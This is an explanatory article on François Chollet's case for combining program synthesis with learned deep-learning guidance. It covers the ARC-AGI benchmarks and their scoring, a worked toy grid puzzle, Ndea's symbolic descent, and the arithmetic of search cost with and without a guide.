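# Does program search need learned guidance? François Chollet's argument, and his case against relying on scaling alone

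## Program search, learned guidance and the ARC puzzles

Program search, or program synthesis, is the part of computer science that tries to make computers find programs automatically. A person supplies a specification, often just a few inputs with their expected outputs, and an algorithm looks through possible programs until one fits. The number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, a problem called combinatorial explosion. François Chollet argues that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, can provide the guidance such a search lacks. He thinks general intelligence will need the two combined, and that bigger networks alone will not achieve it. When Knoop and Chollet (2024) made this case in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, most of the industry believed that bigger networks alone would be enough.

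Chollet, who created the popular deep learning framework Keras and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles for testing AI, left Google after ten years, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. He then started Ndea, a laboratory that pursues the combination of program search and learned guidance he argues for, with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. The two also founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the puzzles and runs yearly contests on them.

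### A small puzzle, solved by hand

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The invented task below uses numbers for colours and 0 for the empty background.

```
Pair 1                      Pair 2

0 0 0 0                     0 0 0 0 0
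0 2 0 0   ->   0 3          0 5 5 5 0   ->   3 3 3
0 2 2 0        3 3          0 5 0 0 0        0 0 3
0 0 0 0                     0 0 0 0 0

Test input

0 0 0 0
4 0 0 0
4 4 4 0
4 0 0 0
```

The rule is to cut out the shape, mirror it left to right and paint it colour 3. To find this rule by program search, a computer first needs a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of operations for building candidate programs for one kind of task. Suppose the DSL has six operations: *crop* (cut the grid down to the coloured shape), *mirror* (left to right), *flip* (top to bottom), *turn* (a quarter turn anticlockwise), *recolour* (paint every coloured cell colour 3) and *double* (place two copies side by side). The rule is then the three-step program crop, mirror, recolour.

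On pair 1, *crop* leaves the rows 2 0 and 2 2, *mirror* makes them 0 2 and 2 2, and *recolour* gives 0 3 and 3 3, which matches. On pair 2, the same steps give 5 5 5 and 5 0 0, then 5 5 5 and 0 0 5, then 3 3 3 and 0 0 3, which also matches. The verifier checks whether a candidate is right by running it on the examples and comparing the results. This program has passed, so the solver runs it on the test input and answers with the rows 0 0 3, 3 3 3 and 0 0 3.

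The second pair helps rule out wrong programs. If *turn* replaces *mirror*, the program still gets pair 1 right, because the corner shape looks the same either way. On pair 2 it produces a grid three rows high and two columns wide, and fails. A solver with only the first pair could have accepted the wrong program and given a wrong answer to the test, because a verifier can only reject programs that fail on its examples.

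Choosing one of six operations at each of three steps gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible programs. Twelve of them pass pair 1, and six pass both pairs. Those six use the same three operations in every possible order. A computer can check all 216 almost instantly, but real tasks need more operations and longer programs, and the number of candidates grows steeply with both.

### Guidance, learned and unlearned

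A search need not try candidates in arbitrary order. In the toy puzzle, both outputs are smaller than their inputs, and *crop* is the only operation that shrinks a grid, so a correct program must include *crop*. The outputs contain colour 3 and the inputs do not, so it must also include *recolour*. These two deductions cut 216 programs to 30 before the computer runs any of them.

Unlearned guidance narrows a search without any training, using hand-written heuristics, logical deduction or simplicity rules such as trying short programs first. Program synthesis relied on it for a long time. Swarat Chaudhuri's survey of the field describes searches that build programs piece by piece from the rules of the DSL and discard every branch that provably cannot meet the specification. It also describes searches that keep a pool of candidates and modify them by mutation and crossover, as in biological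 evolution. Chaudhuri writes in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* that logical methods help little where logical requirements do not constrain the problem tightly.

Learned guidance uses a model trained on data to decide what the search tries first. Chaudhuri's early example is RobustFill, a neural network that takes input-output examples and produces a probability distribution over programs. A search then generates programs from that distribution. In the toy puzzle, a network trained on thousands of solved tasks might rank *crop* near the top whenever the output is smaller than the input, without anyone having written that rule. It might also learn regularities that would be hard to write down. The deduction about *crop* cannot be wrong, but a learned guide relies on probabilities and can misdirect the search on a task unlike those it trained on.

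### Fitting weights and searching over programs

Deep learning and program search both look for a function that turns the given inputs into the given outputs, but they look in very different ways. A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights *w*. A loss *L*(*w*) measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves all of them a small step downhill,

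*w* ← *w* − η ∇*L*(*w*),

where η sets the size of the step, and then repeats this very many times. It works because a small change in the weights makes a small change in the output, so there is always a slope to follow.

Programs in a DSL have no gradient to follow. No operation lies halfway between *mirror* and *turn*, and swapping one for the other changes the result abruptly. The search therefore has to propose a whole program, or a piece of one, run it and check the result. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that program synthesis can work from a couple of examples, while machine learning needs a lot of data for reliable results. In his example, a network trained on a large amount of data to sort lists of five numbers needs complete retraining for lists of ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. He also notes that recognising handwritten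 digits is easy for a network but very hard for a hand-written program.

The line between the two is less clear than this suggests. Test-time training adjusts a model's weights on the examples of the task it is solving. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) treat this as refining a program whose "code" is the weights. They also describe CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and A. Gu that starts from a random network and trains it on a single puzzle using only gradient descent, with no branching search. Whether that counts as program search depends on how broadly one defines the term.

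### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 and later renamed them ARC-AGI, for artificial general intelligence. In every version, each task has its own logic, so practice should not help, and the tasks assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which children acquire very early and which covers things such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The set sizes for the first version come from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), those for the second from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on evolutionary search for ARC, and those for the third from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper (2026).

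| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Static grids, up to 30 × 30 cells, 10 colours | Same as ARC-AGI-1 | Turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid, 16 colours |
| Public tasks | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 25 games |
| Semi-private tasks | 100 | 120 | 55 games |
| Private tasks | 100 | 120 | 55 games |
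| What counts | Tasks solved, two attempts per test input | Same as ARC-AGI-1 | Levels completed, and in how few actions |

ARC-AGI-2 exists partly because brute-force program search solved too many of the original tasks. Its designers therefore combined several interacting rules in one task. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape.

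Anyone can download the public tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set, so it has to send those tasks to outside companies. It requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but concedes that some leakage is still possible. The contests score entries on the private set, and entries run without internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model. Scores on different sets are not interchangeable. ARC Prize's testing policy considers public and semi-private scores to be in good agreement if they are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

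Budgets differ even more. Contest entries for ARC-AGI-2 get 12 hours on modest hardware for 120 hidden tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page, the contest compute budget is $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. For its own leaderboard, the Foundation will spend up to $10,000 on a single run, 200 times as much. Contest and leaderboard results therefore measure different things. The budget matters a great deal in an argument about search, because a large enough one lets a system try millions of candidates.

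A human score of 100% on an ARC benchmark means that people solved every task between them, not that each person did. Two people took the original private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, and every task was solved by at least one of them. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested 407 members of the public in person and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved independently. Testers completed 66% of the test pairs they attempted. ARC-AGI-3 has the same threshold, with about ten people trying each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished the public game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35, which is also public.

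ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with interactive games. The player sees a grid and a few available actions, which can include up to five keys, an undo and a click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. In the older puzzles, a solver can check a candidate program against the example pairs, whereas here the player has to gather that evidence by acting, and the number of actions affects the score.

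The score for a level compares the number of actions *a* that the AI system took with a human baseline *h*:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², with a cap of 1.15.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives example scores for a baseline of 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The baseline is the number of actions taken by the upper-median first-time player on that level, the third best of four or five. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed this after finding a level where one lucky early choice could decide the minimum number of moves.

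A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number so that the easy opening level counts least. If a system finishes the first four levels of a five-level game, using twice the baseline number of actions on each, it scores 0.25 on each of those levels and 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or about 17%, on the game. Even at human efficiency on those four levels, it could have scored at most 10/15, about 67%. To save money, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also sets a cut-off on each level at five times the human median number of actions.

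Only actions that change the game count toward the score. Reasoning steps and tool calls don't, so a system could test thousands of hypotheses between two moves without hurting its score, as long as its total cost stays under the cap. The score can also be affected by the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. At launch the Foundation planned to publish official scores without a harness. Its current policy allows two conditions and labels them separately: a minimal harness that lets any model carry notes forward, and one that uses the model provider's own tools for managing long conversations.

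### Four claims

Four claims tend to travel together in this debate, and Chollet's writings support each of them in some form.

1. Program search needs some guide, since blind enumeration is hopeless for all but short programs.
2. The guide must be learned from data.
3. The learned guide must be joined to an explicit search, one that proposes separate candidates and checks them.
4. Scaling up deep learning alone will not reach general intelligence.

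Evidence can support one of these claims without supporting another. If a solver with no trained parts solved hard ARC tasks by deduction and hand-written heuristics, that would count against the claim that guides must be learned, but not against the need for a guide. In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, Cole and Osman (2025) argue for using deep learning on ARC, with training on the fly during the test. If their approach clearly outperformed all others, learning would look essential, and a separate search over symbolic programs would look optional.

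The claim about scaling is also hard to assess because people mean different things by the word. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet means adding layers and training data, in other words pretraining. Companies also scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and test-time compute, the computation a model uses on the problem in front of it. If a model improves because it thinks longer about each puzzle, the result may support his doubts about pretraining, while the model's makers count it as a success for scaling. A large model might also learn to propose, check and discard candidates in its written reasoning without being programmed to. In that case, explicit search could be necessary and scaling could still have produced it.

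## Chollet's argument that deep learning must guide program search

Chollet proposed program search as the way past deep learning's limits before he proposed that neural networks should guide it. In May 2017 he published two essays on the Keras Blog. In *The limitations of deep learning*, he argued that gradient descent can learn only a narrow class of programs. In *The future of deep learning*, which he called "completely speculative", he predicted that models would become more like ordinary software and a search process would assemble them. Neural networks would handle pattern recognition within these programs, but he gave them no role in guiding the search. He later reused the essay's closing list of predictions almost word for word in *Deep Learning with Python*, adding a new prediction that deep learning would heavily guide the search.

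Chollet makes his argument in these texts, his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, and several talks. This section puts the pieces in order.

1. An intelligent system can deal with situations that nobody prepared it for, and to do so it must build a new program for each of them on the spot.
2. New situations are mostly recombinations of familiar pieces, so new programs can reuse old parts.
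3. Reasoning depends on comparing structures exactly, and fitting a curve by gradient descent gives a system only comparison by distance.
4. Searching over discrete programs supplies the exact kind of comparison, and needs very few examples.
5. The number of possible programs grows so fast that an unguided search finds only short ones.
6. Useful programs are arranged smoothly enough that a network trained on many solved problems can guess roughly where a solution lies.
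7. Nothing except a trained network can prune the search well enough.

These premises imply that general intelligence needs program search guided by deep learning. The first premise is close to a definition, since Chollet defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as efficiency at acquiring new skills, which he distinguishes from skill itself. The growth in the number of programs is a mathematical fact, but how much it hinders search depends on how long the useful programs are. The other premises are empirical and could be false.

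Chollet's conclusion that deep learning must guide program search depends on the claim that only a trained network will do, which is the claim he argues for least. He writes that deep learning *can* make program search efficient, and he doubts that either kind of comparison gets far alone. There is already some evidence against the claim. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports a score of 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 with a search that uses no neural network.

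### New programs from old parts

In the 2024 talk with Knoop, Chollet used functions to illustrate how knowledge can be ranked by how abstract it is. A bare fact is a function with no arguments, so it always returns the same thing. Many related facts can be organised into a function of a variable *x*, which fills the gaps between known cases but may go wrong far from them. A true model, such as the procedure for adding two numbers, gives the exact answer for any input. The next level is the ability to generate new models unaided, and the level above that is the ability to do so from very little information, which is what Chollet means by AGI. He placed the language models of 2024 somewhere between organised facts and true models, and said that scaling the same approach would not enable them to generate their own models.

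Generating a model for a new situation would be impossible if the situation had nothing in common with earlier ones. Chollet's "kaleidoscope hypothesis" is that the world recombines a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning", as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns out of a few glass beads. For example, someone from the 17th century who saw a jet plane might describe it as a large, loud metal bird that doesn't flap its wings. On this view, intelligence has two parts, extracting reusable pieces from experience and recombining them on the fly. Chollet thinks deep learning does a decent job of extraction during training, though it needs a lot of data, but can't recombine the pieces at test time.

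He supports the hypothesis with examples, such as the analogy between electromagnetism and gravity or the similarity between silica crystals and ice. These show that some reuse exists, but not how many pieces a system would need or how many it would have to combine for a typical problem. Whether a search is feasible depends on those two numbers. Results on ARC can't settle the question either, because its designers built the tasks from a small set of shared concepts, so the hypothesis is true there by design.

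### Two kinds of abstraction

Chollet thinks abstraction starts by comparing several things and then drops the details that don't matter. Knoop and Chollet think there are exactly two ways to do this.

Value-centred abstraction compares things by a continuous distance. Chollet's example is a person who keeps finding beetles in the garden. After seeing enough of them, the person can merge similar beetles into a few prototypes and compare each new beetle only with those. If the only feature were length, beetles of 9, 10 and 11 millimetres would give a prototype of 10, beetles of 29, 30 and 31 would give one of 30, and a new beetle of 13 would be grouped with the small ones. This kind of comparison is fast but approximate, and it becomes reliable only after many examples. Chollet puts perception, intuition and all of modern machine learning in this category.

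Program-centred abstraction means finding exact matches in structure between programs. A programmer who notices that two functions contain the same steps moves those steps into a third function and calls it from both. Each program can be drawn as a graph, with operations as nodes and the flow of data as links. The task is then to find a part of one graph that exactly matches a part of the other, which is called a subgraph isomorphism. Suppose that one ARC puzzle has the solution *crop*, *mirror*, *recolour* and another has *crop*, *mirror*, *double*. The abstraction is the shared sequence *crop*, *mirror*. Two examples are enough to find it, and the puzzles don't need to look alike. Chollet assigns reasoning and planning to this kind of abstraction.

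Chollet thinks that nearly all thought mixes intuition and reasoning. Recognising the objects in a scene involves some reasoning about how they relate, and a mathematician starting a proof already has a vague idea of where it will go. He compares them to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but warns that the comparison with the brain is only a metaphor.

Chollet himself also weakens the division between the two kinds of abstraction. In the textbook he calls them "more of a spectrum", because one can to some extent reason by embedding programs in a continuous space, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients passes through any set of points. Conversely, a computer does its continuous arithmetic with ones and zeros. This leaves him claiming that each kind of problem takes far fewer resources to solve with one kind of abstraction than with the other.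 That is easier to defend than a claim of impossibility, but the resources needed can fall as methods and hardware improve.

### Why gradient descent gives only one of them

In his 2017 essays, Chollet describes a neural network as a chain of simple geometric transformations. Each layer moves points in a space, much as a person uncrumples a paper ball one movement at a time. Gradient descent needs a slope at every point, so the whole transformation has to be smooth. The network can learn a mapping if a smooth one exists and the training examples cover the inputs densely. Chollet estimates that a network would need thousands or even millions of launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people who have worked out the physics need one or a few.

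Step-by-step logic fits this picture badly. Adding 1 to 4998 changes one digit, but adding 1 to 4999 changes all four, because the carry runs through the whole number. Chollet writes that a Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) trained on hundreds of thousands of additions reaches very high accuracy but still makes mistakes, because it interpolates between sums it has seen and never learns the rule for carrying. He says language models are about 70% accurate at addition when they don't run code.

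Chollet claims that most programs cannot be learned as networks, for several reasons. Some programs cannot be computed by any network of practical size. For others, such a network exists, but the transformation is too complex for gradient descent to find, or nobody has the data to train it. Only the first reason is a limit on what networks can represent. Better training methods and more data could reduce the other obstacles. "Most programs" also includes a vast number that nobody will ever want.

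One of his examples has not held up. In 2017 he wrote that a deep learning model could not be trained to read a product description and produce the code, even with millions of descriptions, each paired with source code written by engineers. Coding agents built on language models now write code from such descriptions. Chollet discussed these agents in Y Combinator's interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (March 2026). According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an AI-generated summary of the interview, he attributed their success to rewards that a computer can check, such as unit tests, and not necessarily to any greater ability to handle new problems.

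That explanation fits his scheme, because a test is a verifier, but it came after the fact. In *The future of deep learning* he had written that his points also applied to reinforcement learning, and that the form of the training loop was "not fundamentally important". But training on checkable rewards, which is reinforcement learning, turned out to matter a great deal.

These agents don't refute the premise if it is only that networks are bad at carrying out programs. Writing a sorting program is a different task from sorting a list. A network that writes the program has to produce a familiar kind of text, and an ordinary computer then does the sorting exactly. Chollet needs this distinction anyway, because he also claims that networks are good at guessing which program to try.

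### Quick guesses, exact checks

Program search avoids the need for dense examples, but because of combinatorial explosion, Chollet concludes, it can so far produce only very short programs.

In the 2024 talk, Knoop described an experiment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each ARC-AGI-1 task and checked each program against the example pairs. This method solved 43% of the tasks. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so each equal gain required several times more programs than the one before. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task. He contrasted this with people, who see a couple of possible rules and check those.

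Greenblatt's system was already a program search with learned guidance, although Knoop treated its result as brute force. GPT-4o is a trained network, and its candidates are far better than random strings of operations. The computation the system needed still grew exponentially, so a trained guide can give a search a better starting point without changing its exponential growth. Chollet's argument needs a guide that does better than GPT-4o did, and whether anyone can train one is an empirical question.

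Chollet illustrates the guide's role with a chess player, who calculates step by step but only for a few moves, chosen by an intuition built up over many games. Pattern recognition makes the exact calculation feasible. Chollet expects program search to work the same way, with a neural network in place of intuition, and cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, as an early example of a related approach. With six operations to choose from at each step, there are about 60 million possible ten-step programs. If a guide could narrow the choice to two plausible operations per step, 1,024 would remain. But the search can't find a solution that the guide has ruled out, however carefully the verifier checks the rest.

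Chollet also uses the example of a Paris metro map. The metro is a set of stations joined by links, and finding a route normally means searching through those links. A traveller with a map can see that the destination lies to the north-east and ignore the lines that go elsewhere. The map places discrete objects in a continuous space, where distance and direction give quick estimates that are usually good enough. Chollet wants to use deep learning to make a similar map of programs.

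The metro is a favourable case because stations have real positions in a city, and neighbouring stations tend to be a short ride apart. Programs have no such layout, so whether a useful map of them exists is a factual question, probably the one the argument depends on most. Chollet writes in the textbook that "evidence so far" indicates the space of useful programs "may look a lot like a continuous manifold", meaning a smooth surface within a larger space, but he doesn't say there what the evidence is.

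The guide also has the weaknesses Chollet finds in deep learning. He imagines training it on millions of successful searches, so program search saves data on each task but needs a lot of it to train the guide. A learned guide is also least reliable on tasks unlike its training data, and he cares most about programs that solve unfamiliar problems.

His framework has an answer. The guide's guess only has to be roughly right, because the search checks every candidate exactly. And if new problems reuse old pieces, as the kaleidoscope hypothesis claims, they are closer to what the guide was trained on than they look. The answer holds only as far as that hypothesis does. When familiar pieces appear in an unfamiliar arrangement, the guide might rank the right pieces highly but give little help in ordering them.

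### Where the network goes

Chollet describes two places for a network in a combined system. It can sit inside the program, for instance as a perception layer that turns an image into discrete objects for the search to work with. It can also sit outside the program and direct the search, by proposing a rough sketch of the program or reducing the number of branches to consider at each point. The 2017 essays cover only networks inside the program. Recurrent networks repeatedly apply the same transformation inside a loop that a human has written, and Chollet imagined networks that could also make free use of *if* branches, variables, sorting and lists. He thought generating such networks would be far more tractable than generating source code directly, as systems like Greenblatt's do.

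For ARC, he proposed two maps that a guiding network could draw.

A map of grid states places every possible grid at a point in a continuous space. The solver finds the points for the input and output grids, draws a line between them and looks at which grids lie along it. These should roughly match the intermediate steps. In the toy puzzle from the previous section, the line for pair 1 would ideally pass through the cropped shape and then the mirrored shape before reaching the recoloured one, and the solver could read off the steps *crop*, *mirror*, *recolour*. Chollet said that in the limit this solves program synthesis.

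In the toy puzzle, *mirror* and *turn* give the same output on pair 1, so the same line fits both the right program and a wrong one. The test input has no output grid to aim at, so the solver can't draw another line there. It must extract a program that works on every pair and then run it on the test input.

A map of program space places each program at a point, so the solver can start near the likely answer and try its neighbours. Chollet's idea of a program sketch fits this approach. If a network proposed "*crop*, something, *recolour*" for the toy puzzle, the search would have six programs to run instead of 216, and only the one with *mirror* in the gap would pass both pairs. Programs that do similar things must lie close together on this map, even when their texts differ, but the map doesn't need a line through plausible intermediate grids.

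In the 2024 talk, Chollet said he strongly believed that people would crack ARC-AGI within a few years with a solution built directly on these ideas. In the textbook, he expected research interest in learned heuristics for program search to grow over the next 10 to 20 years.

### A library that grows

Programmers rarely write everything from scratch. They download good code that others have written, for example to fetch a web page. Chollet has wanted AI systems to do the same since 2017. In his view, a system that keeps writing similar subroutines for different tasks should turn them into one general subroutine and store it in a shared library. Program-centred abstraction can produce the general subroutine because it finds the part that two programs share. The library can also hold trained networks, such as one that recognises objects. In the textbook he adds that all instances of the AI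 would share the library, so each problem would need solving only once.

*François Chollet on the end of scaling*, The Decoder's account of a talk he gave in 2025, also describes the library. In that account, deep learning first extracts reusable abstractions from large datasets and fills the library with them. On a new task, it suggests promising candidates, and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. The system would add any new abstractions it finds along the way to the library, and would also get better at suggesting candidates.

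If the library stores *crop*, *mirror* as a single new operation, the toy vocabulary grows from six operations to seven and the solution shrinks from three steps to two. The solver then has 7 × 7 = 49 two-step programs to try instead of 216 three-step ones. But most entries in a large library are useless for any given task, and with 600 entries there are 360,000 two-step programs. As the library grows, solutions get shorter but each step has more options, so Chollet's plan depends more on good guidance as it succeeds. The guide would also have to keep learning, because a network trained before an entry existed has no experience of when to use it.

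### Ndea and symbolic descent

Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea in 2024 to build this. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company, lists a team of 15 in its company profile, *Ndea*. The name combines the Greek words *ennoia*, intuitive understanding, and *dianoia*, logical reasoning. On its website, Ndea describes program synthesis as the key to AGI and deep learning as the way around its computational bottlenecks, and calls the two "equally important". It compares the state of program synthesis in 2025 to that of deep learning around 2012, and rates its chance of success as "low, but not zero".

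By the spring of 2026 Chollet was describing the work differently. In a clip that Ndea posted from the March interview, he said the company was trying to build "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using symbolic descent. According to Summify's summary, Ndea wants to replace the fitted curve of ordinary machine learning with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, and to find that model with symbolic descent instead of gradient descent. Chollet put the odds of success at about 10 to 15%.

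The preference for short models comes from the principle of minimum description length. For data *D* and a candidate model *M*, one adds up two lengths,

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*),

where *L*(*M*) is the length of the model when written out and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the length of whatever the model fails to explain. The best model has the smallest total. Take the hundred numbers 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 300. The rule "three times the position" is very short and leaves nothing unexplained. A table of all hundred numbers also leaves nothing unexplained, but it is as long as the data and gives no clue about the next number. The principle holds that the shorter model is more likely to generalise.

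However, a shorter model is not easier to find. The search can use total length to compare two candidates, but not to choose which one to try next, and Chollet gave that second job to deep learning. The term "descent" suggests a method that starts from some model and improves it step by step. Symbolic models have no gradient to follow, so something else has to supply the direction of each step, and a trained network is an obvious choice. Hand-written rules or random mutation could also do it, but their guesses would be worse.

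Some evidence suggests that the network keeps this role. Summify's notes on the interview include an unnamed example of deep learning guiding search and compare it to the principles Ndea applies to program synthesis. Y Combinator's profile still lists merging deep learning with program synthesis as the company's first goal, although the wording comes from Ndea's launch statement. Both are weak evidence, and Summify's summary describes the aim of symbolic descent without explaining how a step works. The most plausible reading is that Chollet still wants networks to guide the search but no longer wants the finished model to be a network.

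This second change conflicts with the textbook, where he called it unlikely that anyone would reduce perception, such as digit recognition, to discrete reasoning. To replace neural networks in general, compact symbolic programs would have to handle perception too. If Ndea finds short programs that do, the textbook's division of labour between the two kinds of abstraction is wrong. If it doesn't, symbolic descent will cover only part of machine learning, and the programs will still need neural networks inside them, as he proposed in the 2017 essays.

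Chollet also seems less committed to learned guidance as the only route. According to Summify's summary, he said in the same interview that genetic algorithms, which in their basic form use no trained guide, could produce major breakthroughs with investment on the scale that language models receive.

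## What theory says about the cost of search with and without a guide

Chollet claims that an unguided search finds only short programs and that a search with a good guide can reach longer ones. Simple arithmetic can test both claims for straight-line programs, which run a fixed sequence of operations with no branches or loops, like the three-step solution to the toy puzzle.

### Counting programs

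If a DSL has *b* operations, there are *b*ⁿ programs of *n* steps, because each step can be any of the *b* operations. If the DSL has 100 operations and a computer tests a million programs a second, testing every five-step program takes almost three hours, and each additional step multiplies that time by 100.

| Steps | Programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
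| 7 | 10¹⁴ | 3 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

Each extra step multiplies the time by 100, so faster hardware helps very little. A computer a thousand times as fast gets only one and a half steps further in the same time.

The estimate is too low because real operations take arguments, such as which colour to paint or which object to move, and each argument adds another choice. But many programs do the same job, which makes a correct one easier to find than the estimate implies. In the toy puzzle, six of the 216 programs were correct, so random guessing would need about 36 tries on average. Blind search fails when correct programs are rare, usually because even the shortest one is long. In the calculations below, *n* is the length of the shortest correct program, and no other program of that length works.

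Long programs need surprisingly few examples. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, restate a classical result about a search that tries programs in order of length and keeps the first one that fits *m* examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs on which this program errs is at most

[*n* ln *b* + ln(2*n*²/δ)] / *m*.

For ten steps, 100 operations and δ = 0.01, the part in brackets is about 56, so 1,000 examples keep the error below 6%. Doubling the program's length squares the number of candidates but doesn't quite double the number of examples needed. The result assumes that the examples and the new inputs are drawn at random from the same source. It guarantees nothing for an ARC task, because the task has only a few pairs.

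Gradient descent has the opposite problem. Singhal and colleagues use a puzzle called parity, where each input is a string of 100 bits and the label depends on whether ten hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. The rule is a very short program, but knowing nine of the ten positions gives no clue to the label, so the loss has almost no slope to follow. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of hidden positions. For a simplified form of gradient descent that rounds each gradient to *r* bits, they prove that learning the rule takes at least on the order of √(1.7 × 10¹³) / 2ʳ examples. That is roughly 16,000 examples for 8-bit gradients. At 22 bits or more, the bound falls below one example, so it is uninformative for a puzzle of this size.

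For ordinary networks, their experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem. They trained a small language model on 100,000 parity examples, and it got every training example right but only about half of the new ones, no better than chance.

### What a guide of fixed accuracy buys

Suppose a guide assigns probability *p* to the right operation at each of a program's *n* steps. A program sampled from the guide is then correct with probability *p*ⁿ, so finding a correct one takes (1/*p*)ⁿ tries on average. Blind guessing among *b* operations is the special case *p* = 1/*b*.

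| Probability of the right operation | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (blind, 100 operations) | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |
| 0.9 | 3 | 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 1 | 3 | 23,000 |

For ten-step programs, a guide that picks the right step half the time cuts the search from 3 million years to about a millisecond. But search time still grows exponentially with program length. The guide only lowers the base from 100 to 2, or to 1.1 if it is more accurate, so long enough programs still take too long to find. To keep the average around 1,000 tries, a guide can be wrong half the time on ten-step programs, but only about 7% of the time at 100 steps and 0.7% at 1,000. The error rate has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to length.

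This matters less if useful programs are short. ARC tasks don't require programs of unlimited length, and a base of 1.1 keeps the search small for a few dozen steps. Chollet's kaleidoscope hypothesis doesn't specify the number of pieces, which is *b* in this calculation, or the number that a typical problem combines, which is *n*.

The guide also doesn't have to be equally accurate at every step, because the number of tries depends only on the product of the probabilities it gives the right operations. A guide that gives the right operation probability 0.9 at nine steps and 0.01 at the tenth needs about 260 tries. The search can therefore stay short even if the guide gives one right operation a low probability, as long as that probability isn't zero.

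Singhal and colleagues express the same idea without steps. If a guide puts total probability *P* on good programs, the size of the search is effectively 1/*P*, however many programs exist. They tested this by asking language models to propose up to five Python programs from 100 examples and keeping the one that did best on another 100. On the parity puzzle with ten hidden positions, GPT-5 scored 100% on new inputs when it could run code while thinking and 50% when it could not. Three open models with 30 to 33 billion parameters also scored about 50%. GPT-5's result doesn't show that five guesses were enough, because the limit counts only finished proposals and GPT-5 could have tested and rejected many others first.

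No method solved the task whose labels came from SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. A program that calls SHA-256 is short and easy to check, but the scrambled labels don't reveal which function to call, and no model happened to propose it.

### Levin's universal search

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the mathematician Leonid Levin stated that every search problem with a quick check has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor. The algorithm needs to know nothing about the problem except how to check an answer. As the Computational Complexity blog post *Universal Search* (2003) describes it, the algorithm lists all programs in some order, spends half of its computing time on the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, and stops when one of them outputs a correct answer. If program number *i* is the fastest solver, the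 search takes at most about 2ⁱ times as long as that program alone.

The usual version shares out time by length, not by position in a list. As Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it, a program of *L* bits gets a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the time. If it needs time *t* to produce its answer and check it, the search finishes within

2ᴸ × *t*.

Theorists call the method optimal because the factor 2ᴸ is the same for inputs of every size. But the factor doubles with each extra bit of program length, so in practice the search still runs into the combinatorial explosion. If the best solver runs in a millionth of a second, the search may take 13 days when the solver is 40 bits long and 38 billion years when it is 80 bits long. A ten-step program in a DSL of 100 operations takes about 66 bits to write down.

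Theorists have tried to shrink the factor. Hutter constructed an algorithm that takes only about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus a fixed start-up time. But the start-up time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof that the program is correct. In a 2010 abstract listed in ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*, the computer scientist Luca Trevisan asked whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial.

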